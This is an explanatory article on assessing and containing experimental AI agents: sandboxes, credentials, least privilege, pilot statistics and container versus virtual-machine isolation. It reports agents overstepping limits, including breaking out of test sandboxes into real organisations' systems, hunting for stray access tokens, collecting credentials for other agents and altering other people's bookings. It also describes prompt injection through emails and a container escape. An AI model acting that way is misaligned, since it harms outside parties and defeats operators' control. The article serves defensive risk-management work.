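# Risk assessment and containment of experimental AI agents

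## What are experimental AI agents, and what does it mean to contain them?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses actions, carries them out with tools and reads the results. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, but with tools it can run programs, edit files, log in to accounts or send data over a network. An agent that goes wrong may therefore delete a database, not just give a wrong answer as a chatbot would.

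An experimental agent is one that somebody runs for testing, research or trial use in a setting where its behaviour is not yet well known. Because the setting matters as much as the model, a coding agent that thousands of programmers already use becomes experimental again when a company first connects it to a payroll system.

Containment is the set of technical limits on what an agent can reach or change, whatever it tries. Running an agent on a computer with no network connection is a form of containment, but a written instruction to stay off the internet is not, because the agent could ignore it. The subject drew wide attention in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that during an internal test its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Nine days later Anthropic's *Investigating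 three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which the company's model, Claude, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

### One coding task from start to finish

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small task through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The harness, a program around the model, turns this request into a much longer text called the prompt. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of the tools the model can call, a description of its network access and the folders it may write to, the name of the current folder, and finally the user's request.

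The harness sends the prompt to the model, which replies with a request for a tool call, in this case a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the expanded prompt back to the model. This repeats, for hundreds of tool calls if the task is long, until the model replies with no tool call, only a message to the user that the diagram is in place. A run is one such attempt at one task, from start to stop.

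The model produces only text. Every effect on the user's files passes through the harness and the tools, so an operator can set limits there that hold regardless of what the text contains. However, Bolin points out that the sandbox in Codex covers only the command tool that Codex supplies. Tools that users add from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails. A user can therefore sandbox an agent in good faith and still have connected it to a tool that the sandbox doesn't cover.

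The agent can draw a diagram without a password. If the user next asks it to publish the new README to the team's shared repository, it needs a network connection and a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. If that credential covers deleting as well as publishing, the agent can also use it to delete what is in the repository.

### Three sources of harm

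An agent with these parts can do harm if it makes a mistake, if an outsider tricks it, or if it goes beyond what it was asked to do in order to finish its task.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) describes a permission system for the company's coding agent and gives examples of both mistakes and overreach from an internal incident log. In one example, a user told the agent to cancel "my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else. In mistakes of this kind, the agent often treats something as its own, or as test material, when other people depend on it.

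An attacker can trick an agent through its prompt. When the agent reads a web page or an email, the harness puts the text into the same prompt as the user's request, and the model may follow any instructions in that text. This is called prompt injection. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Security testers planted instructions in an email and used them to extract sensitive information without the user's knowledge. Because the agent already has access to the user's computer, the attacker doesn't need it.

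Overreach is harder to spot because the agent is working towards the user's goal. In another entry in Anthropic's log, an agent lacked authorisation for a step halfway through its task. Rather than ask for it, the agent began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which somebody might have issued for different work. In other entries, one agent uploaded an engineer's token to an internal cluster and another tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager and notes that it looks like reasonable problem-solving carried past what the user had authorised.

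The fourth entry on Anthropic's list is a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. Before the summer, the company said it did not currently see this in practice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its agents' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. Most of those actions were still overreach, on a very large scale, by agents trying to get the answers to the test they were taking. But some agents stopped reasoning about their own task and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the other agents, which is difficult to explain as overeagerness to complete the assignment. The border between overreach and a separate goal is probably not sharp.

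People disagree about which source of risk is most worrying. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he fears prompt injection more than accidental damage. That seems right for an assistant that reads strangers' email all day. But the OpenAI incident happened without an outsider tricking the agents, and by the company's account, no human directed their dangerous actions.

Clearer requests may prevent some mistakes, and filters on incoming text may catch some injections, but neither does much to prevent overreach. Containment does not depend on knowing which of these problems is present. For example, a sandbox with no route to the production database protects the database from both confused and hijacked agents.

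### The vocabulary of containment

A sandbox is an environment where an agent's code runs separately from other systems. It may be a container, which isolates processes but shares the host operating system's kernel, or a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. The agent can write and run programs inside the sandbox as it would on any computer, and the separation is meant to keep any problems from affecting other systems.

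Egress is the network traffic that leaves the sandbox, and the routes it can take out. Operators seldom eliminate it. A coding agent usually has to install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, and the service that delivers them connects the sandbox to something outside it, even when the operator has turned off web browsing.

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Ezell and colleagues list unneeded tools or permissions among the conditions that lead to incidents, because an attacker who hijacks the agent can use them too.

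An agent's blast radius is everything it could damage or disclose if it did the worst its access allows. In the README task, if the agent can write only to the project folder and has no network access, the worst it can do is ruin the folder, which a programmer who keeps earlier versions elsewhere can restore in minutes. If the same model doing the same task also has the credential for the shared repository, the blast radius grows to include all the work that credential can overwrite. If it has the password to a customer database, the blast radius extends to the customers too.

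Lockdown means stopping runs, revoking credentials or cutting network access, in response to a warning or as a precaution, to limit harm that has begun or looks likely to begin. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an opinion piece by a manager at the security company Forescout, argues that nobody can improvise a lockdown once an agent starts to behave unexpectedly, so the means of stopping it must already exist and staff must have rehearsed them. A vendor of security products has an interest in making this argument, but preparation does matter, because an operator who does not know which credentials an agent holds cannot revoke them quickly.

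Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs its own configuration and any task that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

### Two papers from the 1970s

The underlying problem is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on his own confidential data. Lampson thought computer scientists already knew well enough how to keep such a program from reading or altering files without permission, so he asked how the customer could keep it from passing the data to the program's owner.

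The program can leak the data in many ways. It can leave the data in a file for its owner to collect, send a message to another program, or encode a little of the data in the bill for its services. It can also vary how hard it works the machine, so that a second program can read the data bit by bit from changes in the machine's performance. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for carrying information at all. In his account, a leak is also harder for the customer to notice than a job done badly, because bad results are evidence of the failure, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

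Forbidding a program to call any other program would be enough to confine it. Lampson named this rule total isolation but dismissed it as "quite impractical", since even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can carry information. Under his weaker rule, if a confined program calls another program, the customer must either trust that other program or confine it too. The operating system cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it, and Lampson warned that writing a trustworthy one is hard.

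Lampson was concerned with leaks, and agents can also do damage, but his weaker rule still fits them closely. The add-on tools that Codex does not sandbox are programs that a confined agent calls, and so is a service that delivers packages. Someone has to trust or confine each one, and an operator who has done neither has a gap, even if no agent ever finds it. Lampson also observed that confinement is a constraint on a program while it runs, not a property of the program, so the same agent may be well contained on one computer and uncontained on another.

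Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined confinement in nearly the same way, as letting a borrowed program access data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. The paper is known mainly for its eight design principles. One of them, least privilege, originally applied to every user as well as every program. Another is to minimise the machinery that many users share and depend on. This matters for agents because if a thousand runs fetch their software through one service, a flaw in that service could affect them all.

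A third principle, fail-safe defaults, covers cases where nobody has made a decision. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* illustrates it with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and people inside may use only in an emergency. Applied to an agent's network, the principle means starting with no connections and adding the necessary ones by name, rather than starting with an open network and listing what the agent may not reach. Either list will have omissions. If a necessary destination is missing from the permitted list, a task fails and someone complains, whereas an omission from the forbidden list leaves a route open while everything appears to work.

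### Why capability tests run without the usual safeguards

Released products rely on more than containment. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and separate programs called classifiers block activity that looks dangerous. Before release, a developer wants to know what the model can do without these safeguards, partly to decide how strong they need to be. The developer can't learn this from a test with the safeguards on. For example, if a classifier stops the model from breaking into a practice target, the test shows how the classifier responds but gives very little information about whether the model could have broken in.

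OpenAI followed this reasoning in the test that led to the Hugging Face incident. The test used ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To estimate the models' maximum capability, OpenAI ran it without the classifiers used in its released products and on models that were less likely to refuse. In its August technical report, OpenAI says the models also lacked the products' standing instructions and automatic review of actions.

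This leaves an agent that its operators have told to attack something, that refuses less than usual, and that may be more capable than any model on the market. Containment then has to provide protection that in a released product comes from several safeguards. It cannot be total, for roughly the reason Lampson gave. OpenAI wanted its agents to have a usable computer, with a command line, a browser and the ability to install packages, and for some tasks that required a limited connection.

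Some safeguards can stay in place during a test. Refusals and blocking classifiers distort the measurement, but a monitor that only watches, and alerts a human when an agent leaves its assigned target, distorts it very little. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the guardrails of its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe, and it now intends to strengthen both protections and monitoring during tests.

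### Four situations

The recorded cases differ in which barriers separated the agent from the outside world and which barriers the operator believed were in place. Both matter for judging the operator.

Some experimental agents have run without containment. Ezell and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave an agent remote access to a computer. The agent made system changes he had not intended, and the computer became unusable. The agent was working with ordinary access to a real machine, so no safeguard had failed.

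In other cases, the operator had built containment and it failed. OpenAI's test environment of July 2026 had sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic, but the agents got past them through a flaw the company did not yet know about. However, one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May.

An operator can also believe an agent is contained when no containment is in place. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tests were supposed to take place in isolated, fictional environments, but a misconfiguration prevented this. The company discovered the problem when it reviewed 141,006 past runs after OpenAI's disclosure. According to TechRadar, the instructions had told the models they were in a simulation. This situation is easy to confuse with failed containment, but the remedy differs.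 Trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before the first run would probably have revealed an open route, but the same check can pass in an environment with an undiscovered flaw.

Finally, an operator may leave a connection open on purpose. Some of OpenAI's research tasks needed material from the web, which the company supplied through a central service with its own controls. In May 2026, an agent in one such run was looking for a missing file and used a Hugging Face user's access token that someone had left publicly exposed. OpenAI had not chosen this use of the connection, and the controls did not prevent it.

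## What should a risk assessment cover before an agent is given tools?

Someone always decides what an experimental agent can reach, even if only by leaving a default setting unchanged. In a risk assessment, the operator makes that decision deliberately before the first run, while it is still easy to change.

Suppose a programmer at a small online shop wants a coding agent to replace an outdated software library throughout the shop's code, and nobody has tried the agent on this code before. She plans to give it write access to the code repository, a token for the cloud account where the shop runs, and an open internet connection. The agent needs the repository to make the edits, and it could use the cloud account to check that the shop still works and the internet to look up anything it doesn't know.

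Two government documents cover much of what an assessor should ask. One is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote. The other is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

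### The task and its need for each tool

The programmer should first ask whether the task needs an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping a low-value process. IMDA adds that a program with fixed steps works better for some purposes. Replacing a library in hundreds of places takes some judgement, so an agent is a reasonable choice here.

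Each tool then needs a reason tied to the task. The agent has to edit files, but not delete branches or change the repository's settings. It needs access to the new library and its documentation, but not to the rest of the web. IMDA gives nearly the same example of a coding assistant that may not need broad web search if it already has curated access to current documentation. The programmer can run the final check herself once the agent has finished, so the cloud token only saves her some time. A workable rule is to withhold a tool unless someone can name the step that would fail without it.

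### Credentials, systems and indirect routes

Next, the programmer inventories the credentials, writing down who issued each one, what it permits and when it expires. She finds that the cloud token is her own, that she created it two years ago with no expiry date, and that its holder can delete the customer database and the backups.

IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This limit is useful, but it would not help much here, because the programmer has permission to delete the database. The company gave her that permission because experience has taught it to trust her not to misuse it, and it has no such experience with the agent.

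Indirect routes are harder to list. An automated build system tests every change to the main branch of the shop's repository and publishes it to the live shop with its own credential. An agent that can write to the main branch can therefore change the live shop even if the programmer withdraws the agent's cloud token. The repository may also contain old credentials left in a configuration file.

IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which the assessor maps all the workflows and follows how untrusted data could move through them. The programmer can also use this map to work outward from the agent, checking what each system it touches can do in turn, until she reaches systems that can't do any harm.

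The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and these actions appear in the logs as the trusted agent's. Anyone who had assessed the minor tool by itself would have rated it low-risk.

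An organization can keep the inventory short by forbidding connections that nobody has examined. The pharmaceutical company MSD, a case study in the Singapore framework, by default restricts agents built into a vendor's software to that vendor's own systems. MSD does this because vendors test their agents within their own products and may not have tested how they interact with other products.

### The model's abilities and habits

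The assessment should cover what the model is capable of, because a model that can find and exploit security flaws needs stronger barriers than one that can't. Developers publish test results for their models, but the results depend on the test conditions. A score for a model without a command line is weak evidence of what the same model can do with one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating an agent at several levels of autonomy and with different tools.

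A model's habits are what it tends to do when nobody has told it what to do. Anthropic, for example, has logged agents that searched for other access tokens when they lacked authorisation. If a repository contains old credentials, this habit may matter more than any benchmark score.

Some habits appear only in a particular kind of work. Google and three Singapore government bodies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, and found two problems that a coding test would have missed. An agent filling in applications for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had received. In another trial, agents sometimes visited arbitrary web addresses because a malicious chatbot had told them to.

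Good test results are weaker evidence than bad ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current tests of agent security can be sensitive to small changes in wording and capture only part of real conditions, and that agents may behave differently when they are being tested. The programmer should expect a model that has searched for stray credentials in a test to do so again, but she can't rule out that behavior in a model that hasn't, so she should plan for what the model is able to do.

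### The worst outcome, and who bears it

With the access in the original plan, the worst outcome for the company is losing the customer database and its backups, which could close the shop for good. The agent could also harm people outside the company by leaking customers' addresses, exposing their payments through a change to the checkout page, or using the company's cloud account to attack strangers' systems.

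The assessor should list harm to outsiders separately, because they have not agreed to the risk and usually don't know about it. In a small Australian case from August 2026, an AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. An assessment of only the user's possible losses would have found almost none, which shows how easily an operator can overlook harm to outsiders.

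In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice that individuals should restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. But booking a gym class is already a very low-risk task. The problem was the assistant's access, which let it alter other people's bookings. Assessing the task alone would not have revealed that.

### Which actions someone can undo

Both the Five Eyes agencies and IMDA want operators to consider whether an action is reversible. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule after an error, with one that sends emails to people outside the organisation. A contract or a sale is also hard to undo because it creates obligations to other people.

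Dayos, a company that sells business automation, used reversibility to decide how much freedom to give an agent that handles IT requests from the company's staff. It scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests alone, such as password resets. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the last 10 per cent, which include security changes and releases to live systems.

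The scheme is simple enough for a small firm to copy, although the evidence for it is the company's own account. It also classifies password resets as fully reversible, which seems too generous. If the agent resets a password for the wrong person, an engineer can reset it again, but that person may already have read the account's contents.

At the shop, the programmer can restore edited code from the repository's history if the agent can't rewrite that history. She can restore the database only from a backup that the agent's token can't reach. Nobody can recall leaked customer data. "Reversible" should therefore mean that a named person can restore the earlier state and is likely to notice the problem in time.

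### Safeguards and a test of each

The programmer can now match each bad outcome with the safeguard that should prevent it, and test that safeguard. In advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that its makers launched with limited security controls, IMDA tells organisations to attempt the forbidden actions before deployment and confirm that the restrictions hold. For the shop, she would try from inside the sandbox to open a website that is not on the permitted list, write to the main branch and contact the live database. Every attempt should fail. She should also stop a harmless run halfway, to find out whether the stop control works and how long it takes.

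Testing some safeguards takes more than a single direct request for forbidden data. Knovel Engineering, a Singapore consultancy, tested a property company's agent, which was supposed to show each employee only the business data that employee had a right to see. The testers used seven accounts across four areas of the business. From each restricted account, they held long conversations that moved gradually towards forbidden subjects, then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. They also offered the agent partly correct guesses about redacted material to see whether it would complete them.

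### Stop criteria and a person who may halt the run

People find it harder to stop a run when it is nearly finished, so they should agree before it starts on what will stop it. For the shop, the stop conditions might include any use of a credential missing from the inventory, any attempt to contact an unlisted address and any edit to the build system's files. IMDA also suggests sending alerts for repeated tool calls within a short time, and refusing actions by default when the human supervisor is unreachable. The Five Eyes agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

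Both documents recommend having ways to interrupt an agent and allocating responsibility clearly. A sensible way to combine these is to name one person, with a deputy, who may halt the run without asking anyone. A colleague with no stake in the deadline is probably a better choice than the programmer, who wants to finish the job on time.

### The same agent with less access

After this exercise, the company revises the plan. The agent works on a copy of the repository in a sandbox and returns its proposed changes as a file, which the programmer reviews and merges. It has no cloud token and tests its work on invented customer data. It can connect only to a mirror, a company server that holds copies of approved packages and documentation.

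| | Original plan | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Write access to the main branch | A disposable copy |
| Cloud account | The programmer's own token, with no expiry date | No access |
| Internet | Open | The mirror only |
| Indirect routes | The build system; old credentials in files | The mirror; the programmer's own merge |
| Worst outcome for the company | Loss of the database and backups | A harmful change that passes review |
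| Worst outcome for outsiders | Leaked customer data; attacks from the company's account | Harm from a change that passes review |
| Recovery | Impossible for leaked data | Discard the copy, or withdraw the change |

The model is still just as likely to make a mistake, but the mistake can do less damage. The remaining danger is that the programmer misses a bad change, which could still hurt customers. IMDA calls the risk left after all precautions the residual risk, and leaves each organisation to judge whether it is tolerable.

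With these cuts, the programmer has to merge the changes and check the live shop herself, and the agent can't search the web for an obscure error message. For a single library, these drawbacks are minor. If the company later wants hundreds of such jobs a week, someone will ask to restore the agent's cloud token. The company will then have to assess a more limited token, such as one that works only on a test copy of the shop and expires within the hour.

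### Meta's Rule of Two as a quick screen

A full assessment takes time, but a short test can show early on that a design needs to change. One such test is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, which builds on a similar policy for the Chromium web browser and on Simon Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta". Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do no more than two of these three things within a session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally.

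The shop's original plan fails because the agent would read strangers' web pages, hold the key to the customer database and be able to send data anywhere. After the cuts, the agent still reads text written by strangers, since packages contain documentation, and it still sees the company's private code. But its changes stay in a disposable copy and it can't send messages outside, so the revised plan passes. This assumes the mirror lets no traffic out, which the programmer has to test.

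Meta claims that the rule reduces the severity of security risks "deterministically", meaning that the protection doesn't depend on whether the model resists an attack. This is convincing for data theft, because an agent without private data has none to leak, but less so for other harms. The rule allows an agent without private data to read untrustworthy text and change things, so an attacker could still get it to publish harmful software or damage whatever it has permission to edit.

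The rule addresses only prompt injection, so it does not cover mistakes or overreach. It allows an agent that reads only its owner's instructions to hold the key to a production database, where the agent could delete the wrong table. Anthropic's test runs had no access to the company's sensitive systems or customer data, so they arguably lacked one of the properties at the start, but in some of them the agent still broke into other organisations' systems. Evoke Security (2025) quotes Meta's caution that the rule "should not be viewed as a finish line for mitigating risk." Failing the test is a good reason to redesign an agent, but an agent that passes still needs the rest of the assessment.

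### How much a clean pilot proves

Operators often test an agent on some tasks and give it more access if nothing goes wrong. They can use simple arithmetic to work out how much confidence those results justify.

Let p be the probability that a single run causes a serious failure, and suppose that the runs are independent of one another. The chance that one run goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n runs all go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean pilot, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

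(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a pilot of n runs produces no serious failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The bound is about 3 per cent after 100 runs without a serious failure and about 0.3 per cent after 1,000. If the true rate were higher than 0.3 per cent, a pilot of 1,000 runs would have no serious failures less than 5 per cent of the time. But a rate of 0.3 per cent is still possible, and it would produce about 30 serious failures over 10,000 later runs.

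Failures can matter even when they are so rare that a small pilot is likely to miss them. Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs found six in which agents broke into real organisations' systems, or about 4 in 100,000. At this rate, an operator running a pilot of 1,000 runs would see no such failure about 96 per cent of the time, and would need roughly 70,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

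These figures are only a guide, because the six runs were not independent. Four of them came from the same scenario and affected the same organisation. If failures cluster like this, the choice of tasks matters more than the number of runs. A pilot might find the problem quickly or never find it, depending on whether it includes the troublesome scenario.

Suppose the programmer runs her agent 20 times on each of 50 different tasks. If the task alone determines whether the agent fails, her 1,000 runs amount to only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 6 per cent of tasks, not 0.3 per cent of runs. IMDA therefore recommends testing repeatedly and on varied data, with particular attention to unlikely behaviour that would do great damage.

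A lack of reported failures in a pilot is also weak evidence of safety unless somebody would have noticed a failure. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, but neither the company nor its testing partner knew of any of them until the review in July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed either.

Operators should run pilots because they are good at finding common errors. Removing the cloud token takes minutes and protects the programmer against rare, severe failures better than another thousand runs would.

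### When the assessment goes out of date

A risk assessment made before a run can become outdated, because a long task can create new risks as the agent acquires new capabilities. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticized OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident for relying on a static assessment of the model's intent, made with little context when the test began. In his view, the operator should review the model's abilities and tools each time the agent's situation changes, and decide again whether to let the run continue.

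Alabi spoke three days after OpenAI's first disclosure and before its technical report, so his account of what the company relied on is provisional, but his general point doesn't depend on it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the same weakness in permissions. If a system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, an attacker can later exploit a decision that no longer fits the circumstances. They recommend checking identity and authorisation again at every request.

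Suppose the programmer missed an old cloud credential in the repository, and the agent finds it two hours into the run. The assessment lists no cloud access, so it is now wrong, even though nobody has changed a setting. To reassess, the named person pauses the run, revokes the credential, corrects the inventory and decides whether to continue. The revised plan allows time for this because the sandbox has no connection to the cloud account, so the agent can't use the credential there. Under the original plan, the agent could have used it at once.

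An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, too many for a person to reconsider the risks after each one. Software can compare every request with the list of permitted tools, credentials and addresses. A person needs to step in only when the agent's access changes, for example when it finds a new credential, gains a new tool or starts a second agent. It is also worth checking when the software repeatedly refuses requests, since the agent may be looking for another way to do what was refused. In a notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour and a means of halting the agent among the measures to consider.

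Reassessment still works only for changes that someone can see, and only if they act before the agent does. IMDA notes that agents' speed makes it difficult to detect and prevent unauthorised actions before they cause harm. Reassessment can therefore shorten a problem, but it can't replace the limits that were in place when the problem began.

Changes between runs call for a new assessment too. IMDA suggests defining in advance which changes trigger one, including model updates, modified tools, a new business context, odd behaviour and new regulations. The review can be light for a reworded prompt and full for a new model. A model update is probably the easiest trigger to miss, because the supplier may make it without the agent's programmer doing anything.

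Planned increases in access are another occasion for risk assessment. When Singapore's Government Technology Agency introduced coding agents in October 2025, it at first limited them to its own employees and less critical systems, and did not let the agents connect to outside tools. It built central logging and tested further controls before it made the agents available to other agencies.

### What the official and professional guidance leaves out

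The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners recommend mostly the same method as IMDA, including least privilege, threat modelling, human approval for actions that are severe or hard to reverse, gradual deployment and continuous monitoring. However, the Five Eyes agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, while IMDA sets no such general limit. IMDA's case studies include an agent that processes a company's payroll and another that drafts reports on the sources of bank customers' wealth, and an organisation that strictly followed the Five Eyes advice would probably not use agents for either task.

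OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has published a list of ten risks for agents. Giskard (2025) gives them as goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. The list is most useful for helping an assessor imagine what could go wrong. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains, for example, that tool misuse can arise from ambiguous requests and excessive privileges as well as from poisoned inputs, so the list covers some accidents as well as attacks. But its order does not show which risk is largest for a particular organisation.

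OWASP also proposes a principle of "least agency". According to Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, this means giving an agent the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes a little further than least privilege, because an agent that plans its own steps has more ways to go wrong than one that follows a fixed procedure, even if both hold the same credential.

The Five Eyes agencies refer readers to two more general frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Zero Trust Architecture and the AI Risk Management Framework. Under zero trust, a system checks every request for access, including those from inside the network, which is the idea behind the agencies' advice to check an agent's authorisation every time. The AI Risk Management Framework applies to AI systems of all kinds. An organisation can use both to organise its work,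 but it still has to make its own inventory of what a particular agent can reach.

Neither the Five Eyes agencies nor IMDA says how many clean pilot runs are enough or what failure rate an operator may accept. This is understandable because the answer depends on how much damage a failure would do, but it leaves operators free to treat a short pilot as proof that an agent is safe. Harm to outsiders also gets less attention than harm to the organisation using the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners begin by listing the risks as lost productivity, disrupted services, privacy breaches and cyber security incidents, and a reader could easily consider these without thinking of anyone beyond the organisation and its customers.

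Both documents also give little space to the danger of testing itself. They treat testing mainly as a way to make later deployment safer. IMDA advises organisations to weigh the realism of a test environment against the risk of giving an agent real tools too early, but it does not develop the point. The summer's best-known incidents happened during tests, so a laboratory that assesses only the finished product would miss them.

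None of this guidance is binding. The Five Eyes agencies state that their material is general, is not legal advice and creates no liability for them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring predicts that compliance expectations will rise and advises companies to keep defensible records of how they reduced their risks. For the shop, a two-page record would be enough, covering the inventory, the worst outcomes, the results of the safeguard tests and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk.

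## How do containers and virtual machines limit the damage an agent can do?

The shop's revised plan put the agent in a sandbox with a copy of the code and one connection, to a package mirror. The protection this gives depends on how the programmer builds the sandbox, which files she puts in it and what the agent can reach through the mirror.

In August 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released its tools for sandboxing agents. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* sorts isolation into three kinds. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can call and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the agent from escaping onto or damaging the computer that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls which other systems the agent can contact, including the internet. An operator has to check each kind separately. An agent in a virtual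 machine with an open internet connection has good host isolation but no network isolation, so it could attack other people's systems without leaving the virtual machine.

Tooling isolation takes the least effort, and for many agents it is enough. If an agent's only tool looks up order numbers, it can't delete a folder. But a coding agent needs a command line, where the same action can be written in so many ways that it is hard to list the safe commands. Willison describes how Snowflake, a data company, let its agent run certain commands without human approval, until security researchers found that a harmful command could pass as one of them. He doesn't trust such lists and prefers to assume that an agent's commands can do anything its process has permission to do. On that assumption, the operator has to restrict the process itself, which on Linux usually means putting it in a container.

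### What a container does on Linux

Krzyzanowski's *Application Sandboxing* (2020) suggests sandboxes for games from unknown developers and software from dubious websites. A coding agent is a harder case in one respect, because it writes new programs as it works, so nobody can inspect them beforehand.

The kernel is the central program of an operating system. Other programs can use the disk, the memory or the network card only by making requests to the kernel. These requests are known as system calls, and Linux has more than 300 kinds. Software such as Docker creates a container by combining several kernel features to restrict an otherwise ordinary process.

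Namespaces restrict what the process can see. A process namespace shows it only the programs inside the container, so it can't stop any others. A mount namespace gives it a separate tree of files, and a network namespace gives it separate network connections, or none. A user namespace lets the process act as administrator inside the container while the host treats it as an ordinary user, although many installations leave user namespaces off.

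Linux uses control groups to limit how much memory and processor time a container can use and how many processes it can run. If an agent writes a program that endlessly starts copies of itself, the kernel blocks new copies once the container reaches its process limit, and the rest of the computer keeps working. Control groups don't limit what the agent spends on servers it rents from a cloud provider.

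System-call filters restrict which kernel functions the process can call. By default, Docker blocks several dozen calls that ordinary programs rarely need, such as those that load new code into the kernel or restart the computer. Blocking a call also prevents the agent from using it to reach the kernel code behind it, so a flaw in that code matters less.

A container starts with its own files, which the operator can throw away afterwards. To let the agent work on real files, the operator mounts a folder from the host, making it accessible inside the container. If the agent deletes a file there, the file is gone from the host too. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three ways to mount a folder in Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The last option is a sensible compromise, although presumably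 the agent can still overwrite a good file with a bad one.

An operator can also apply some of these restrictions without building a full container. Claude Code runs commands in a light sandbox that the operating system enforces. By default, these commands can read files, but they can write only inside the project's workspace and cannot use the network. Anthropic says the sandbox cut Claude Code's requests for permission by 84 per cent, so it made the agent more convenient as well as safer.

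### Why a shared kernel is a weaker barrier

All the containers on a computer share one kernel, which handles their system calls and uses namespaces to keep them separate. If a flaw lets an agent take control of the kernel, the agent can bypass that separation, reach every other container and take over the host. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and researchers regularly find new flaws in it.

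A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel. A hypervisor presents this guest kernel with simulated hardware, such as a disk and a network card. An agent that takes over the guest kernel controls the virtual machine, but it would need another flaw, in the hypervisor or the simulated devices, to reach the host. These usually have a much smaller attack surface than a complete kernel.

Meta's personal assistant, Muse, gives each user a virtual machine and runs the agent in a container inside it. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports that security researchers escaped the container but did not show a way out of the user's virtual machine, and that Meta fixed the flaws before the researchers published their findings. An attacker could still have taken that user's private conversations and stored credentials, but the separate virtual machines protected other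 users better than containers sharing one kernel would have.

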